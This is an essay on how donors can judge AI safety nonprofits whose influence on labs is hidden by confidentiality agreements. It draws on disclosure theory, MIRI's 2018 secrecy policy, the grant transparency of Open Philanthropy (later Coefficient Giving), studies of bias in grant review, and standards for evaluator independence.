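Discounting can also reward organizations for signing an NDA as an excuse for having no evidence. Suppose NDAs cover half of the organizations in each group, 15 with influence and 35 without. A donor who learns that an organization is covered then gives it a 30% chance of having influence. The 35 organizations with neither influence nor an NDA get a zero chance, because they were free to prove something and didn't, so they have a reason to sign one. If they all do, only 15 of the 85 organizations under NDAs have influence, and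 the chance falls to 18%, which hurts the 15 influential organizations that already couldn't speak.

Bird (2018), in *Dynamic Disclosure with Uncertain Disclosure Costs*, found the same pattern in a model of companies. If investors don't know how much disclosure costs a company, they can't tell whether it is silent because of high costs or low profits. Low-cost companies can then hide poor results among the high-cost companies, which raises the value of the low-cost companies and lowers the value of the high-cost ones. Bird assumes that a company can't credibly reveal its costs, so investors ignore any claims it makes about those costs. A nonprofit may be better placed, because a lab can confirm that an NDA exists and what it covers.

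A donor who discounts uncheckable claims should therefore excuse an organization's silence only where a contract requires it. Epoch AI kept quiet about more than its contract required. The donor could ask when the organization signed, whether it tried to get better terms and whether it has since asked for permission to publish. An organization that has stayed silent for three years without asking for permission has a poor excuse.

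The timing of a disclosure can also reveal that an organization had been withholding information. Jung and Kwon point out that this happens when managers speak up only after investors hear bad news elsewhere, to show that things aren't as bad as feared. Epoch AI's statement on FrontierMath was much better than continued silence, but it had the same effect because it came after a contractor's complaint.

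An organization that publishes bad news whenever it is free to gives donors more reason to believe that confidentiality explains its silences. But in Bird's model, investors who see a company disclose conclude that it has little to lose by disclosing, and they judge it more harshly if it later goes quiet. If Fernhill publishes its failed tests for two years and then stops, its donor will rightly want to know why. A confirmed NDA would then be a good explanation, and a much better one than if Fernhill had never published anything unflattering.

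A donor who can't see the evidence may be able to defer to someone who has. Deferring gives the largest justified change in belief, from 30% to 77% on the figures above, and it can distinguish an organization with real influence from one that only has a good story. It is unfair to organizations that can't have their evidence reviewed, because they know nobody suitable or because the lab won't allow it. It could also harm donors as a group, because if many of them defer to the same person, one mistake will misdirect all their money.

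Deferring to a trusted reader rewards organizations for impressing that reader, which isn't quite the same as influencing labs. They can impress the reader by choosing what to show. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarizes earlier research showing that unraveling fails when the audience doesn't know how much evidence the sender has and the sender can't prove that it has no more. In one model it describes, from Shin (2003), the sender can show any part of the evidence and withhold the rest. Fernhill could likewise give a trusted reader the emails in which the lab accepted its advice and withhold those showing that the lab had already ordered the fix. If such selection raised the reader's rate of mistaken confirmations from 10% to 40%, a confirmation would raise the chance that Fernhill influenced the lab only to about 46%, barely above where Fernhill's own claim would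 put it.

None of the three rules works well for every claim. Donors should probably ignore claims that an organization could have supported in public but chose not to, since Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies to that kind of silence. If a contract really does prevent the organization from giving proof, discounting is a better default, provided donors give such claims less weight as they become more common. Donors should defer only to a reader who could look for contrary evidence and would have reported finding it. A reader who saw only what Fernhill selected should move donors little more than Fernhill's own word would.

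## What have funders done with evidence they could not publish or see?

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the mathematics and computer science of safe AI, announced that it would keep most of its new research secret. Four days later it opened its annual fundraiser, so donors had to decide whether to pay for work they would not see. Large funders more often hear confidential advice or see private evidence, then tell the public only part of it. MIRI has received money from both kinds of donor.

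MIRI's case is better evidence of how donors treat hidden research than of how they treat hidden advice, because no lab had imposed the secrecy and MIRI wasn't claiming to influence labs.

### Why MIRI stopped publishing

Nate Soares (2018), who led MIRI, set out its policy in *2018 Update* with help from colleagues there. MIRI would keep results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit for safety. The new work sought foundations for AI that people could understand and direct more easily than today's machine learning.

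Soares's main worry was that a good theory of safe AI might also help people build more powerful AI. He illustrated this with two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors, which makes a calculation's answer more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster. Probability theory can't itself recognize a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. He thought MIRI should publish results widely if they were like interval arithmetic, but that publishing results like probability theory might speed up the technology MIRI feared. He also thought it very difficult to tell in advance which kind a result would be.

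He also thought secrecy made MIRI's researchers more productive. Some had been avoiding ideas they might later have to suppress, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Writing up half-formed ideas took time and seemed to benefit few outsiders.

If a particular result is dangerous, that is a reason to hide it. Saving time by not writing is a much weaker reason to give donors, because a group with nothing to report would save the same time. Soares's evidence that secrecy helped also came from the researchers themselves, who presumably enjoyed working that way.

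He acknowledged that it would be "harder for prospective donors to know whether our work is worth supporting". He expected MIRI to accept this drawback more or less in full, which it could do because money had become less of a constraint. As a rough test, he suggested that people who weren't excited by MIRI's older public theories probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. One of those theories was about how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved.

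A donor can use this test to decide against giving, but it is much less useful to one who admired the older work, because a group with excellent taste can still spend three years on an idea that fails. Soares's examples of groups with which MIRI might later share its findings included other closed safety teams but not donors.

MIRI's fundraising appeal (2018) gave donors plenty of other information. MIRI expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019, up from $2.1 million in 2017, and had about a year and a half of reserves. It had run eight workshops for computer scientists that year, which had produced one full-time research hire and about ten good candidates. It also listed recent public results from its older research program, which it called relatively small. Donors could use this information to judge whether MIRI was solvent and growing, but not to judge the new research, which was a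 large part of the reason for the growth. The following May, MIRI told supporters in *2018 in Review* (2019) that research had "continued apace".

### What MIRI's donors did

One regular donor published a long comparison of AI safety organizations every year to help others decide where to give. The donor had been a summer fellow at MIRI, had friends there and had donated for many years. The new policy left the donor in an awkward position. Refusing to fund anything secret might lead researchers to reveal dangerous ideas to get money, but funding anyone who gave assurances that their secret work was important would attract charlatans.

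The reviewer also thought of several mundane reasons a research group might publish nothing. It might have failed to produce anything publishable, its staff might enjoy believing they had exciting secrets, or it might be doing something it was ashamed of. MIRI's researchers were evidently clever, which suggested they at least believed in the work, but other clever, isolated teams have spent years on pointless projects.

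The reviewer considered two ways donors could decide whether to support MIRI's secret work. They could rely on the researchers' moral character, but the reviewer didn't know the staff of MIRI, or of many other organizations, to be scrupulous enough for that. Or a few major donors could read the work and tell everyone else whether it deserved support. This resembles using a trusted reader, but the reviewer had no sign that MIRI was doing it.

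The reviewer gave MIRI nothing in 2018, mainly because of its lack of disclosure and partly because it already had a large budget and reserves. The money went to two organizations that the reviewer could assess from their published research. The reviewer also planned to start paying individual researchers for useful work they had already done, which avoids guessing whether hidden work will succeed. The reviewer printed these decisions in a simple letter-substitution cipher to encourage readers to think for themselves.

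A year later the reviewer's opinion had hardly changed. MIRI had by then suggested that its progress in 2019 was slower than expected, but the reviewer gave this little weight because organizations' descriptions of their own success seemed to depend mostly on how optimistic or salesy they were. A donor who can't see the work therefore has trouble learning much even from an organization's report of slow progress.

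Many other donors kept giving. MIRI raised $951,817 from 348 people in that first fundraiser, almost twice its main target of $500,000, according to its *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). In 2019 it set a goal of $1 million and raised $601,120, including matching funds, from more than 250 donors, according to its *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020).

The fall of more than a third may not mean that donors lost patience, because MIRI's income also depended on matching campaigns and on the price of cryptocurrency, which some of its donors held. Asked about the policy's effect, a MIRI employee said it wasn't clear there had been any, and was surprised that more people hadn't stopped donating. A colleague dated the policy's first announcement to April 2017, and donations rose that year, probably helped by a cryptocurrency boom. The fundraisers show that an organization can go largely silent and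 still raise a lot of money, but not whether its donors judged the secret research well or simply kept trusting people they already liked.

### An anonymous review worth millions

MIRI's largest grants came from Open Philanthropy, which mainly advised the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. In 2016 it gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about MIRI's research, and it published those reservations. In October 2017 it gave $3.75 million over three years. It explained the larger grant publicly in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, attributing its change of mind largely to one very positive review.

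Open Philanthropy didn't name the machine learning researcher who reviewed MIRI's work on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It did describe the reviewer's qualifications. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, and both the field and at least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers considered them outstanding. MIRI's work was already public, but the reviewer's identity and reasoning were hidden. Most donors could have downloaded the research but would not have known whether it was good, and Open Philanthropy had also found it hard to judge.

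Open Philanthropy also admitted that, on balance, its technical advisers' opinions and arguments still left it skeptical of MIRI's research. A donor thinking of copying the grant would have become far too confident if told only that an outstanding expert loved MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable qualifications who was as enthusiastic. With the illustrative figures used earlier for trusted readers, one confirmation raises a 30% chance to 77%, but one confirmation and one independent refusal together raise it only to about 43%.

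The funder's decision could still be reasonable, because it was asking whether MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable", not whether it was probably valuable. One well-informed enthusiast among several doubters is decent evidence of such a chance. The funder said it wouldn't normally make a comparable grant on such a review alone, and that it also valued MIRI's distinctive perspective and long history with the problem.

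Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, so other donors had to provide the rest. The annual reviewer disliked this practice because it either makes outside donors do their own costly research or leaves good projects short of money. Most of those donors couldn't consult an outstanding machine learning researcher.

After MIRI's research went private, Open Philanthropy gave it another $2.65 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, both for general support. The grants alone do not show whether Open Philanthropy had seen any of the secret work. It may have asked for a confidential briefing, or again relied on its confidence in the people involved. Small donors who were reassured by the grants needed to know which it had done.

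### From full explanations to a list of grants

Open Philanthropy began with unusually high standards of openness. It grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that makes public recommendations. In *Challenges of Transparency*, Holden Karnofsky recalled wondering, when GiveWell started, why big foundations wrote so little about the thinking behind their giving. Until September 2016, Open Philanthropy published in-depth accounts of most grants. For the others, it linked to *Why We Don't Write in Detail About Every Grant*, so readers knew that a fuller account was missing.

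It gave up that default in 2016. In *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, Karnofsky (2016) described a "rapidly growing gap" between the reasons the funder had for its beliefs and those it could share publicly without great effort. He had spent more than 70 hours on two posts about why AI risk was a good cause for philanthropy, but they only outlined the full case, which rested on many long conversations with experts.

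The gap between what funders know and what they publish is mostly due to the effort of writing it up. A program officer who has talked to fifty researchers may have heard no secrets and still be unable to put what they learned into a report. Karnofsky also gave reasons closer to confidentiality. Publishing a grantee's plans on a contested policy could help its opponents, and staff tended not to publish notes of conversations with close contacts. He said Open Philanthropy would share more with particular people when it had a specific reason and trusted them to keep the information confidential.

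Outside readers can't tell why a funder left out its detailed reasons for a grant. If Open Philanthropy gave none for a grant to Fernhill, the reasons might have been secret or just tedious to write down. A small donor would need Open Philanthropy to say which.

Karnofsky thought that GiveWell, by contrast, should keep explaining nearly everything, because it exists to advise the public and cites its transparency as a key reason to follow its advice. It looks for charities it can recommend based on information that it can disclose and others can verify, so donors can check much of the reasoning themselves. An organization whose best evidence belongs to a lab would struggle to meet that standard of disclosure.

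Open Philanthropy kept publishing short summaries of most grants until mid-2025. Its staff drafted them and sometimes let the grantee suggest corrections. It left some grants unpublished to protect people's safety or the effectiveness of their work, and others because the grantee wanted privacy, according to its *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*.

Coefficient Giving lists the "vast majority" of its grants in public databases, according to its current policy, *Our Process for Publishing Grants*. In rare cases, it leaves out a grant because publishing it would endanger the grantee's safety or privacy or make its work much less effective. Readers know that some grants are missing, but they can't tell whether Coefficient rejected an unlisted organization, never considered it or funded it without publishing the grant.

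Coefficient Giving explained in *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) that its early "radical transparency didn't scale well". Openness remained one of its values but was no longer central to its identity. It changed its name partly because it now works with many donors, who can pay into its funds for particular causes. So it now publishes less about each grant while inviting more people to contribute. Those contributors may well get fuller explanations in private.

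### Betting on work that only the funder can judge

Coefficient Giving is willing to fund projects that will probably fail if the possible benefit is large enough. Its *Hits-Based Giving* compares two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieving nothing. Coefficient regards them as equally promising, since 10% of 5,000 is 500.

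Secrecy makes the second kind of grant easy to oversell. Suppose Fernhill tells a donor that it has a 10% chance of persuading a lab to adopt a safeguard that would save 5,000 lives. If the real chance is 2%, the expected benefit falls from 500 lives to 100. The donor can't watch the negotiations and would learn little from their failure, since they would fail nine times in ten even if Fernhill was right. Coefficient suspects that its own models and intuitions are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to lean toward safer grants.

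When Karnofsky first set out this approach in 2016, he said Open Philanthropy didn't expect to be able to justify itself fully in writing. He worried that if it tried to, staff would avoid good grants that were hard to explain. The current version doesn't include that principle. Coefficient instead asks for "clear goals and legible outputs" and won't fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like.

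Whether this hurts organizations under NDAs depends on who has to be able to read the outputs. If a Coefficient specialist can see the lab's emails, the funder may be able to assess Fernhill's work even if nobody else can. Senior leaders must approve grant recommendations, but they often defer to the staff who know a cause best. Coefficient also has its investigators forecast how likely a grant is to succeed and then track the results. This could show that a specialist is too easily impressed by private stories, provided somebody eventually learns what the lab did.

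### What reaches a small donor

The Long-Term Future Fund, part of EA Funds, pools donations and supports a good deal of AI safety work. Its managers used to write reports explaining each grant. These were excellent but took a lot of time, according to *EA Funds has a public grants database*, which announced their replacement. The new database lists the recipient, amount and a project summary for every public grant, which helps donors see what kinds of work the fund supports. The old reports were better for judging the managers, because donors could read their arguments and disagree with them.

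| Practice | What the decision-makers could see | What a small donor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2018 appeal to individuals | Its finances and older research, but not the new research | The same |
| The annual comparison of AI safety groups | Published research, finances and conversations with staff | The reviewer's full reasons for giving or refusing |
| Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI | A private review of public research | The verdict, the reviewer's qualifications and the other advisers' doubts |
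| Coefficient Giving's current database | Whatever its specialists saw, which may include private evidence | Usually that the grant exists, but seldom why |
| EA Funds' database | Whatever its managers saw | The recipient, amount and project, but not the managers' reasons |
| GiveWell's recommendations | Mostly evidence that GiveWell can publish | Most of the argument, which the donor can check |

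The 2017 grant is the most useful model here for work that has to stay partly secret. Open Philanthropy protected its reviewer but still told readers how much weight it gave the review and who was unconvinced. Fernhill's funder could do the same in perhaps two paragraphs, saying whether it had seen the lab's own response or only heard about it from Fernhill, and whether anyone who looked at the evidence still had doubts.

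A bare database entry contains much less information than it seems to. If Fernhill is listed, a small donor can infer that a professional thought it worth funding, but not whether that professional read the contract and spoke to the lab's engineers or simply liked the director. Such databases also leave out rejected applications, so the donor doesn't learn whether other funders saw the same evidence and declined.

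Matching offers are harder still to interpret. For MIRI's first fundraiser since 2019, the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match donations up to about $1.6 million. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* reports that individuals gave about $1.8 million, earning the full match, and that the total was MIRI's best fundraising result ever. MIRI's strategy had changed a great deal by then, so this support wasn't a late endorsement of its secret research. Donors could tell from the match that a large funder was willing to give, but not what that funder had seen or whether it would have given MIRI the money anyway.

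## Does confidentiality favor well-connected organizations?

Suppose Fernhill's director once shared an office with an engineer who now works at the lab and is an old friend of a program officer at a large foundation. The engineer can't describe Fernhill's advice but can tell the program officer that it mattered. This is private vouching: assuring a funder of an organization's worth on grounds that other donors can't inspect. Oakridge, another invented nonprofit, gave a different lab equally good advice, but nobody at that lab knows anyone at the foundation. Fernhill gets the grant and hires a security specialist, so labs trust it with more access. Within a year, Oakridge has run out of money, while Fernhill has more secret work and more people who can vouch for it.

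Confidentiality can favor well-connected organizations even when nobody prefers a friend to a better candidate. Suppose 200 organizations all claim secret influence, half of them know a trusted reader, and 30 in each half really have influence. On the figures used earlier, the reader confirms 24 of the 30 influential organizations they know and mistakenly confirms seven of the other 70. A donor who wants at least an even chance of influence funds those 31 organizations. The donor turns down the rest because the chance is only 30% for organizations the reader doesn't know, and lower still for those the reader knows but didn't confirm. Each decision is sensible, but the donor has funded seven organizations without influence and rejected all 30 influential ones that the reader didn't know.

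The case for letting donors rely on personal acquaintance is equally good. The engineer may know whether the lab would have fixed the monitoring fault anyway. A program officer who has dealt with Fernhill's director for years knows whether she exaggerates. A donor who ignores such people to be fair to Oakridge loses some of the best evidence available.

Organizations with the most secret work also lose the most public credit. They have little to show the many donors who don't know them, so private vouching may make up for only part of that loss. Outsiders can win support by publishing. In 2018, for example, the annual reviewer of AI safety groups passed over friends at MIRI for two organizations with published research. Outsiders also don't need a lab's permission to test open-weight models. But publishing doesn't help a newcomer whose skill is advising a lab on its internal monitoring.

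### What grant reviewers know and whom they favor

Researchers have tried to separate favoritism from knowledge in public science funding, where they can check years later how good the funded work was. The main study, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), examined grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Committees of working scientists score the applications, and the NIH mostly funds them in order of score until the money runs out.

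An earlier draft, Li (2013), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, gives the design and detailed figures. Li linked almost 100,000 applications to the committees that reviewed them, and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Better scientists get cited more, so simply comparing related and unrelated applicants would confuse connections with quality. Permanent committee members, who serve four-year terms, have more influence than temporary members with similar qualifications. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same total number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent ones.

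Li measured quality by counting later citations of papers that matched each proposal. This worked even for rejected proposals, because applicants had often nearly finished the research and published it anyway.

On average, 21.4% of applications won funding. Each related permanent reviewer was associated with a 3.3 percentage point higher chance of funding. The difference fell to 1.5 points when Li controlled for applicants' records, and to 0.7 points, or 3.1% of the average chance, when she also controlled for the total number of related reviewers. These controls removed nearly four-fifths of the apparent advantage, so a donor can't conclude much just from seeing that a foundation mostly funds people it knows.

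Li attributed about 0.5 percentage points of the advantage, or 2.3% of the average chance of funding, to bias. This bias helped an applicant as much as raising the application's quality by up to a quarter of a standard deviation. But reviewers also judged related applicants more accurately. The link between an application's quality and its chance of funding was more than 50% stronger when a permanent member was related to the applicant. A weak proposal could therefore do worse with a reviewer who knew the field.

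In the draft, Li estimated that treating related applicants as strangers would have lowered the quality of funded research by 2% to 3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports around 3% for the published version. Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias, meaning that the benefits were only slightly larger.

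Li's reviewers had cited the applicants, which is a looser tie than friendship. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) gives stronger evidence of favoritism. The two medical researchers went to court to obtain the Swedish Medical Research Council's scores for 114 applicants for 20 fellowships. About one applicant in eight had a tie to a committee member. The council didn't let that member score the applicant, but the other reviewers still rated applicants with ties 0.22 points higher for competence, on a scale from zero to four, than equally productive applicants without ties.

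An applicant without ties to a reviewer needed 67 more "impact points" to make up the difference. Impact points count an applicant's papers, weighted by how often other researchers cite the journals that published them, and the average applicant had only 40. The estimate is rough because it rests on about 14 applicants with ties, and its confidence interval runs from 29 to 105. Those applicants also had better publication records on average, but the bonus was in addition to the credit they deserved for those records. When researchers later repeated the analysis on newer applications to the council, women scored about 10% higher than men, reversing the bias against women that Wennerås and Wold had found. Applicants with ties to a reviewer still got a bonus of about 15%.

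The Swedish result casts doubt on funders' reliance on recusal, the practice of having people with a conflict of interest step aside. If a program officer leaves the room while colleagues discuss a friend's nonprofit, the colleagues still know about the friendship.

Some ties between reviewers and applicants seem to give reviewers more useful knowledge than others. In *Information Advantage or Bias Related to Social Ties*, Onishi and Owan (2022) studied Japanese economics grants, where several reviewers score each proposal without knowing who the others are. They compared the scores that connected and unconnected reviewers gave the same proposal. Reviewers gave higher scores to people from their own department, university or research field, and to people with whom they had previously applied for grants. The extra points for people in the same department were associated with weaker later research,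 which suggests bias. But the extra points for people in the same university or field were associated with stronger later research, so those reviewers apparently knew something useful. This was especially true of younger applicants, who had published less.

Almost two-thirds of the Japanese reviewers who shared a department with an applicant didn't report a conflict of interest. If all reviewers in that position had stepped aside, rejected applicants without such ties would have replaced 6% to 12% of the winners from the reviewers' departments.

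Hu and Huang (2022), in *Connections and Scientific Grants*, found much more favoritism at China's main funder of basic science. Researchers who had previously shared a grant with a panelist won more than twice as many grants when that panelist sat on a committee, and the effect was much smaller in other years. The timing alone doesn't prove favoritism, because a committee also loses a panelist's knowledge when the panelist leaves. But connected winners published weaker work than unconnected winners both before and after the grant. Afterward, they had 15% fewer citations and 9% fewer first-author papers.

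Closeness to a reviewer's field can hurt an applicant. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues studied proposals at a US research university and found that reviewers tended to give lower scores to work nearer their own fields. An AI safety researcher who reviews a rival's secret work might likewise be too harsh.

A donor can apply this to trusted readers. Suppose a stranger would confirm influence for 60% of the organizations that have it and 10% of those that don't, while a friend who knows the work well but is slightly biased in its favor would confirm 90% and 20%. If the donor starts with a 30% chance that an organization has influence, the stranger's confirmation raises it to 72% and the friend's raises it to 66%. A refusal to confirm lowers it to 16% if it comes from the stranger and 5% if it comes from the friend. So the donor should give a well-informed friend's confirmation slightly less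 weight than a stranger's, and the friend's refusal considerably more.

These studies can't show whether favoritism outweighs knowledge in AI safety. NIH reviewers judged written proposals, and Li could later count citations, but a funder that supports secret advice to a lab may never learn whether the advice worked. It therefore has less chance to notice that a trusted friend is often wrong. The studies also cover only people who applied. Li told the American Economic Association that students outside a "clubby" field may decide not to enter it. Love reported for Northwestern University's business school that Li also suggested researchers who expect bias may put less effort into their work. Oakridge's founders may likewise never start it if they expect only insiders to get funded.

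### Ties among labs, funders and nonprofits

Some ties between Anthropic and the funders of its likely evaluators are close and well documented. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (March 2026), Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic, led the development of its latest safety policy and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. He also co-founded Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which has funded AI safety since before Anthropic existed. Many AI safety organizations grew out of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good per dollar. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for one of the movement's conferences in February, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence team combined.

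Connections extend even to the reporting, since Transformer has disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. Staff also move between labs and evaluators. For example, some METR employees previously worked at OpenAI.

None of these ties shows that a funder chose a worse organization because it knew the staff. The most direct accusation in Transformer's article comes from Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to stop the development of more powerful AI. She said Coefficient Giving didn't fund her organization "because they serve Anthropic's interests." Coefficient may instead have thought that a campaign for a pause would fail or do harm. Outsiders can't tell which from the refusal alone, and Coefficient doesn't usually publish its reasons for rejecting groups.

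Transformer also expected PauseAI and MIRI to get little of the money that Anthropic's staff will give away. But MIRI is fairly well connected, given its grants from Open Philanthropy. If Transformer is right, these donors may care more about whether an organization agrees with a lab's general approach than whether it knows the lab's staff.

A shared outlook is harder to guard against than friendship. Many people at organizations that monitor Anthropic see AI risk much as its employees do. A trusted reader with the same views might sincerely think Fernhill's advice was important, while someone with a different view of the danger would call it trivial. A second reader from the same circle would probably make the same mistake, and requiring readers to declare friendships would not reveal it. Coefficient has acknowledged part of this problem, writing that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic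 funding for AI safety and asking other funders to help correct its blind spots.

Nonprofits have set different rules on taking money from AI companies and their employees. METR refuses money from AI companies. It told Transformer that it also took none from their executives or from people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and that in practice it was usually much stricter. Epoch AI accepts money from labs. The Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and MIRI had no published policy on donations from lab employees when Transformer checked.

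The funders' own rules matter at least as much, because the person deciding on a grant may have worked with the applicant. A donor to a pooled fund should ask whether grantmakers recuse themselves in such cases and, given the Swedish results, whether someone outside their circle also reviews the application.

It would help to know how often newcomers' grant applications succeed, but the public grant databases list only winners. If a fund made 40 grants last year and five went to new organizations, it might have turned many newcomers away, or it might have received only six applications from them. A fund could publish how many newcomers applied and how many it funded without revealing anything about a lab.

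### Lab employees as informed donors

Lab employees may soon be among the largest donors to AI safety. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at that price. The company plans to put 5% of its shares into a charitable fund. Pollard also cites a May estimate that the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to philanthropy.

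Much of this money may go elsewhere or never arrive. Transformer valued the founders' pledge at $37.8 billion in March. Its value has roughly tripled in the eight months since, and it could fall just as quickly. Anthropic described the pledge as voluntary and revocable in a filing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until next spring. But even a thousandth of the founders' pledge would be $112 million, more than seven times what METR was seeking for its three main workstreams in late 2025.

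Some of these donors have evidence that the NDA hides from other donors. An engineer on the lab's monitoring team, for example, knows whether the fault that Fernhill reported was already on the team's list. If it wasn't, a $50,000 gift from that engineer to Fernhill would be informed by this evidence. But an engineer who trains models might know nothing about Fernhill and give because a colleague recommended it. Twenty gifts from one lab could therefore reflect one person's knowledge.

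Employees also own shares in the company and have friends there, and most presumably believe that its strategy is good for the world. They may sincerely prefer an organization that makes the lab a bit safer to one that would delay its next model by a year. Karnofsky has argued for helping companies do more to reduce risk in ways "that don't slow them down", and Transformer reported that critics see this as motivated reasoning. NIH reviewers stood to gain from attention to their own specialty, but they didn't own shares whose value depended on the result. So a donor shouldn't assume that expertise outweighs bias here as it did in Li's study.

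A gift from employees to a group that had publicly criticized their lab would be more informative, since it would go against their interests. They might still be giving to a friend, but they wouldn't obviously be protecting their shares.

Anthropic's policy requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has acknowledged that its employees "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing. An evaluator that hopes for such donations has a reason to be lenient, even if it holds no shares in the lab and charges it nothing.

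METR refuses donations made by frontier lab employees or at their direction. This weakens the simplest version of the charge that connections bring in money, because METR turns down the donors who know its work best. But its remaining donors have less information for judging its confidential work, and lab employees who want to support evaluation may give to groups with looser rules.

Lab employees' money can also reach an evaluator indirectly. METR accepts grants from the Astralis Foundation and from pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's. Transformer named Astralis and Longview among the likely recipients of Anthropic employees' giving. If a fund's managers choose its grants, an employee who gives to the fund isn't directing money to METR, but some of the employee's money might still end up there. METR's donors should ask whether these funds keep lab employees' money separate.

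*What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* (Woo) reports that charities are already talking to AI employees who expect to sell shares. According to Fortune (2026), some newly rich donors give to "the first credible organisation that shows up with a compelling pitch." An organization whose staff already know people at the lab will usually be first. Other donors put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them the tax deduction now and lets them choose charities later. This gives them time to find organizations they don't know, if they look.

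### The cost of keeping secrets

Before a nonprofit can advise a lab in confidence, it may need secure computers, time to train its staff, and a lawyer to negotiate the NDA. A small organization may be unable to afford a confidentiality system like METR's.

If legal help and security cost an illustrative $250,000 a year regardless of an organization's size, they would take half of the $500,000 that Fernhill is seeking, but only 2% of a $12 million budget. Staff time is just as scarce. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for its eleven weeks at Anthropic, which would be over 40% of Fernhill's staff of six. If only two of the six may see a model's outputs, the other four can't check their work.

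Oakridge also faces a circular problem. A lab wants to see good security before it grants access, but a funder wants to see results from that access before it pays for security. An organization with a friend at the foundation can get funded on trust, without those results. If the lab paid instead, Oakridge would depend on the company it was supposed to judge.

These costs are unfair only when a lab asks for more protection than the information needs. A leaked vulnerability could do serious harm, so a lab has good reason to avoid an evaluator who keeps secrets on an unprotected laptop. But commenting on a draft safety policy shouldn't require the same controls as handling an unreleased model's weights. A lab that demands them anyway limits its advisers to organizations that are already rich, even if it doesn't intend to.

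### Telling unfair advantage from justified trust

A funder could learn a good deal by keeping records of whom it trusted and checking them as secrets come out.

| What to look at | Suggests unfair advantage | Suggests justified trust |
|---|---|---|
| Work that labs later disclose | Organizations funded through private vouching had less influence than others the funder supported | They had at least as much |
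| Readers' refusals | Readers endorse nearly every organization they know | Readers sometimes turn down people they know, and the funder hears about it |
| A random sample of unconnected applicants, given the same reading | Readers confirm them as often as connected ones | Readers confirm them less often |

Examining disclosed work is the best of these tests because it resembles what researchers did in Japan and China, but very little work has been disclosed so far. METR is well connected, and its advice on gpt-oss was detailed and partly effective, as we would expect if trust in it were justified. But this is only one case, and OpenAI approved its publication. A fair test would also need to include organizations that nobody vouched for. Whoever reads a random sample shouldn't know which applicants have friends at the foundation.

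Even clear evidence of favoritism wouldn't show that confidentiality caused it. The NIH's reviewers could read every application in full and still favored people in their own area. A funder should therefore compare the advantage well-connected organizations have when raising money for secret advice with the advantage they have when raising it for published research. If the advantage is much larger for secret advice, secrecy is probably adding to the favoritism. If it is about the same, relaxing the NDAs would do little to help Oakridge.

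## How can hidden influence be checked without full disclosure?

A lab and a safety organization can usually disclose part of their arrangement without revealing anything a rival could use. The easiest step is to announce that they work together and on what terms. METR does some of this on its website, where it labels each model evaluation "Partnership" or "No company involvement". Fernhill could write a similar notice in an afternoon. Donors would learn who pays, whether the lab can block a report, and whether it can leave without telling the public.

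The notice would prove contact, but it wouldn't show whether Fernhill's advice was any good. It could also mislead, because METR uses the same "Partnership" label for its 2023 pilots and for the Sol evaluation, and short summaries of a contract can be imprecise, as the two descriptions of Anthropic's redaction rights in late 2026 suggest. Donors should ask for the actual wording of the publication clause, which rarely contains a trade secret. Releasing it does have a downside for the lab, because the next evaluator will ask for the same terms.

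*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators typically work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and that labs sometimes don't name the evaluators they use. It calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, and for standard terms so that a lab can't shop around for a lenient auditor.

AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, is the closest thing to a common standard so far. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of minimum conditions for a particular evaluation. The evaluator must at least be able to ask the model open-ended questions, and should ideally see its internal workings. The evaluator also needs enough computing power to explore and repeat its tests, and enough time to be thorough. It must control the evaluation's scope, its methods and how the results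 are presented, and be open about its methods.

Adan and colleagues point out that AEF-1 assumes an evaluator already has enough access to be worth assessing. They asked whether evaluators could get that access on their own terms and keep it. In 12 African evaluation projects, teams that designed a test but didn't control the computing power, data, funding or model access behind it had at most partial independence. Fernhill could likewise meet AEF-1 on this year's evaluation and still write cautiously because it wants to be invited back. Bak-Coleman also criticized AEF-1's checks on independence. AEF-1 applies to evaluations, so an organization that only comments on draft policies would have little to report under most of its headings.

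### Marking the gaps and setting a date

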